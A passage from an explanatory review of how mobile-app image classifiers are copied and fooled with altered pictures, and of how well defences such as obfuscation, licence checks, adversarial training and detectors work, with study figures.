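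The researchers copied 27 of 60 hidden models from memory, a higher share than the 19%, because that figure counts each distinct file once. Counting every copy, they could load 35 of 170 hidden models outside the apps, or 21%.

Other extraction tools have done better. In a small trial for *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues found that an earlier method of copying models from memory worked on slightly more than half of the encrypted ones. Some attempts failed because the copied file lacked details such as the input format, which the researchers then learned to recover by tracing the running app.

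Hidden models were also harder to fool, though perhaps not because they were hidden. In the study by Deng and colleagues, attacks defeated 54% of the unprotected models but only 27% of those with hidden files. If hiding the file were the reason, the hidden models the researchers could copy should have been easier to defeat than those they could only query, but the rates were almost the same. Developers who protect their models may also build different kinds of models, or prepare the input in ways the tool couldn't reproduce.

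### Layer names, labels and licences

Renaming layers would block the published method for finding a model's base. Both early studies counted two layers as a match only if their names, shapes and number formats were identical, so a model whose layers had all been renamed would score well below the 80% similarity that both attacks require. An attacker can get around this by comparing only the shapes and number formats.

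Stronger tools also disguise the structure. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues describe ModelObfuscator, which renames layers, hides their weights and adds extra layers and connections. It lowered structural similarity to 67%, below the 80% the base-matching attacks require, though the two similarity measures may not be the same. The model ran about 1% slower and used about 20% more memory. Later researchers showed that an attacker can still recover the model by observing it as it runs. With their tool, DynaMO, an attacker could extract 53% of the weights instead of 99%, but memory use rose by 28%.

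Huang and Chen recommend encrypting the label file, but this wouldn't stop an attacker who can recover the labels from the app's code.

Licence checks seem to have been the most effective barrier. Deng and colleagues found 47 apps that combined closed software with a licence or login, and in 35 of them they could neither run the model outside the app nor query it inside. They advise developers to keep licences on a server and change the credentials regularly. The check is weaker if anyone can open an account, because a registered user can submit altered pictures through normal use of the app.

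Protected hardware would stop an attacker from copying the decrypted model from memory, but Deng and colleagues found no app that used it for this purpose. According to a 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues, protected hardware has to work with many model formats, software systems and processors, and phones still lack a widely adopted system that handles this for developers. Protected hardware can also slow the app down. TZ-LLM, one such design for language models, lengthened the wait for the first piece of the answer by 5% to 28%.

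### Why can an attack still work on a hidden model?

An attacker can often guess the base model without seeing the file's contents. Most of the adapted classifiers in the 2021 study were built on MobileNets, so MobileNet is a good first guess. Huang and colleagues also point out that some file names reveal the base, as two of their ten models had "mobilenet", the version and the picture size in their file names. Encrypting a file doesn't necessarily change its name. An attacker could also make altered pictures using several likely bases and try them all.

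Some defences leave most of a model's weights exposed. The 2026 survey describes NNSplitter, which moves only 0.002% of the weights into protected hardware. A copy of the rest is right only 10% of the time, which makes it useless as a product, but an attacker could still use it to identify the public model the developer started from.

An attacker who can query the app doesn't need the public model it is built on, because they can train a substitute on the app's answers, as Cao and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues suggest blurring the confidence scores that a model gives with its answers. This would hinder attacks that use the scores to estimate gradients, but not the attack by Cao and colleagues, who recorded only labels.

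### Training a model to resist altered pictures

In adversarial training, the developer makes adversarial examples against the model while training it, and teaches it to label them correctly. Using the same symbols as the gradient-sign formula, with δ for the change to a picture, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

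The inner part searches for the most damaging change within the budget. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average damage over the training pictures.

Deng and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial training on 20 randomly chosen app models. PGD-AT trains the model on pictures altered in small steps, five in this test. TRADES also penalises the model for answering differently when a picture changes slightly, and lets the developer balance this against accuracy on ordinary pictures.

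They also tested two input transformations, JPEG compression and pixel deflection, which alter each picture before the model receives it.

The table shows how often three attacks succeeded when they could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, or about eight brightness steps.

| Defence | Gradient-sign | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.9% | 99.2% | 93.0% |
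| PGD-AT | 53.7% | 56.6% | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| TRADES | 45.6% | 47.6% | 57.9% | 50.4% |
| JPEG compression | 81.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Pixel deflection | 63.6% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 68.2% |

The paper's main text reports that the success rate dropped by 37.5% with adversarial training and 17.0% with input transformation (both are percentage points). Each figure is an average over two methods that performed quite differently. Of the input transformation methods, JPEG compression lowered the success rate by only 9 points and pixel deflection by 25.

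Even with TRADES, the best of the four defenses, half of the altered pictures still worked. A count of defeated models might make the improvement look larger, because both kinds of adversarial training brought the average success rate of every attack below 80%, the threshold for counting a model as defeated in the researchers' main test.

They don't report the retrained models' accuracy on ordinary pictures, although they warn that adversarial training can reduce it. Without that figure, a developer can't judge whether the protection is worth having. Making a skin-cancer checker resist altered pictures wouldn't be worthwhile if it then missed more melanomas, especially as outsiders can rarely alter the pictures it receives.

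### How good were the detectors?

A detector is meant to recognise altered pictures, without changing the model, so that the app can reject them. Deng and colleagues tested two detectors that use the features inside the model. Kernel density estimation (KDE) checks whether a picture's features lie close to those of normal pictures. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the distances to a picture's nearest neighbours are spread out, which tends to differ for altered pictures.

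LID scored 82.1% and KDE 71.5%. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, not the share of altered pictures it catches. Guessing would score 50%. If the ratings for both kinds of picture follow bell curves of the same width, and the developer is willing to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, LID would catch a little over a third of the altered pictures and KDE about a fifth.

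Even these scores may be optimistic, because the KDE test used different noise settings for each of the three attacks, and a real app wouldn't know which attack to expect.

The defences also add time at different stages. Adversarial training took 2.8 hours per model on average but adds no time when the app runs. Input transformation needs no retraining and took about 0.03 seconds per picture. The detectors took 1.2 hours to train and then half a second per picture, which would limit a dash-cam app to two frames a second. The paper doesn't specify whether these times are from a phone or a server, and a phone would probably be slower.

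### Did the attacker know about the defence?

Deng and colleagues ran the same three attacks, with the same budget, before and after adding each defence, and they describe no attack adapted to a defence. This is a serious limitation, because an app's defences are in the package that the attacker unpacks.

An attacker who knows that an app compresses pictures can include the compression in the calculation and look for a change that survives it. The rounding in JPEG blocks gradients, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, much as Zhou and colleagues left out rounding when they converted app models. If the app swaps pixels at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions. If the app uses a detector, the attacker can search for a change that fools the model and keeps the detector's suspicion rating low.

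The results for transformation and detection therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't adapt to it. Adversarial training depends less on secrecy, because it changes how the model responds to altered pictures instead of filtering them. NIST's 2025 report notes that stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences, and lists adversarial training among the few that have held up.

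### Would a different base model help?

In 2021, Huang and colleagues advised developers to change the public model's structure and weights as much as possible, because attacks made on the public model succeeded more often when the app's model was more similar to it, across the ten models they studied. The advice may help against that attack, but Huang and Chen later got higher success rates when developers had retrained more layers, because the researchers retrained their surrogate too. An attacker who converts the app's own model doesn't use the public model. The advice could also make the app less accurate, because small developers often have too few pictures to retrain the public layers well.

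Huang and Chen suggest building several models on different bases and letting them vote, so that if an attacker fools one, the others may outvote it. They didn't test this. They argue that it should work because their attack's success rate varied with the base: 44% for MobileNetV2, 22% for InceptionV3 and 20% for ResNet50V2. These figures show that some models were harder to fool. But the altered pictures for each target were made on a surrogate with the same base, so the figures don't show whether a picture made to fool one model would fail on another.

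A rough calculation shows how little voting might add. If the three models made their mistakes independently at these rates, at least two would be wrong on 19% of the pictures:

$$0.44 \times 0.22 + 0.44 \times 0.20 + 0.22 \times 0.20 - 2 \times (0.44 \times 0.22 \times 0.20) \approx 0.19$$

That is hardly better than the 20% for ResNet50V2 alone. Voting would work better if the models that were wrong gave different answers, since no wrong answer would then have a majority, or if a picture made for one base rarely fooled the others.

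Later results on transfer only partly support voting. Mamede and colleagues found that attacks on detectors of faked faces transferred less often between models with different designs or pretraining, which favours using a varied group. But Cao and colleagues used only VGG networks as substitutes, without matching them to any app's base model, and the resulting attacks still fooled the apps on most pictures. An attacker who knows about the vote can also alter a picture to target all three models at once. Running three models takes about three times as much computing as running one.

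It would be more useful if the makers of a public base model trained it to resist altered pictures before releasing it. Developers who froze its layers might keep some of that resistance without doing the training themselves. Neither the survey by Huang and colleagues nor *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, both from 2026, describes such a model for phones. Size alone needn't prevent it, since *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites a 2024 survey in which Huckelberry and colleagues considered adversarial training practical even for microcontrollers, which are far less powerful than phone chips.

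### Do researchers and developers work on these defences?

Research on protecting phone models deals mostly with theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* classifies 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers, which makes 61, although its introduction gives a total of 71. Six of the attack papers (35%) are about adversarial attacks. By the review's count, 27 of the defence papers deal with model theft and none explicitly deals with adversarial attacks.

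The count of zero depends on how the reviewers classified the papers. They describe one system, FakeNN, as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks, but list it only under theft. Huang and colleagues say ModelObfuscator hinders adversarial attacks because it hides the weights an attacker would use. Both systems work by keeping the model from the attacker, not by training it to resist altered pictures.

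The search may also have missed relevant work. The terms for defence papers didn't include "adversarial training" or "robustness". The reviewers could still have found a paper on adversarial training for phones, because the attack search included "adversarial" and they screened both sets of results together. But both searches required a phrase such as "on-device model" or "TinyML", which general research on robust networks, such as the work that produced PGD-AT and TRADES, would rarely use. The review therefore shows only a lack of defence work specific to phones.

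Many apps don't hide their models. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 47 of 120 popular apps (39%) protected theirs. In Deng and colleagues' collection from 2020 and 2021, 552 of the 960 models (58%) had readable files and used public software.

Deng and colleagues found no evidence that any app used adversarial training, input transformation or detection to defend against altered pictures. This finding is more convincing for transformation and detection, which require extra code, than for adversarial training. An adversarially trained model has the same kind of file as any other, so the researchers may have missed some apps that use one.

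In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues say that models lack protection against theft because developers don't know the risk, lack the expertise or have no ready-made tools. The same reasons probably explain the lack of adversarial training, which is harder for others to add later. An app store can modify a finished app, but it usually has neither the developer's training pictures nor a trainable copy of the model. Deng and colleagues suggest that training on the phone could eventually let apps make their models more resistant after release.
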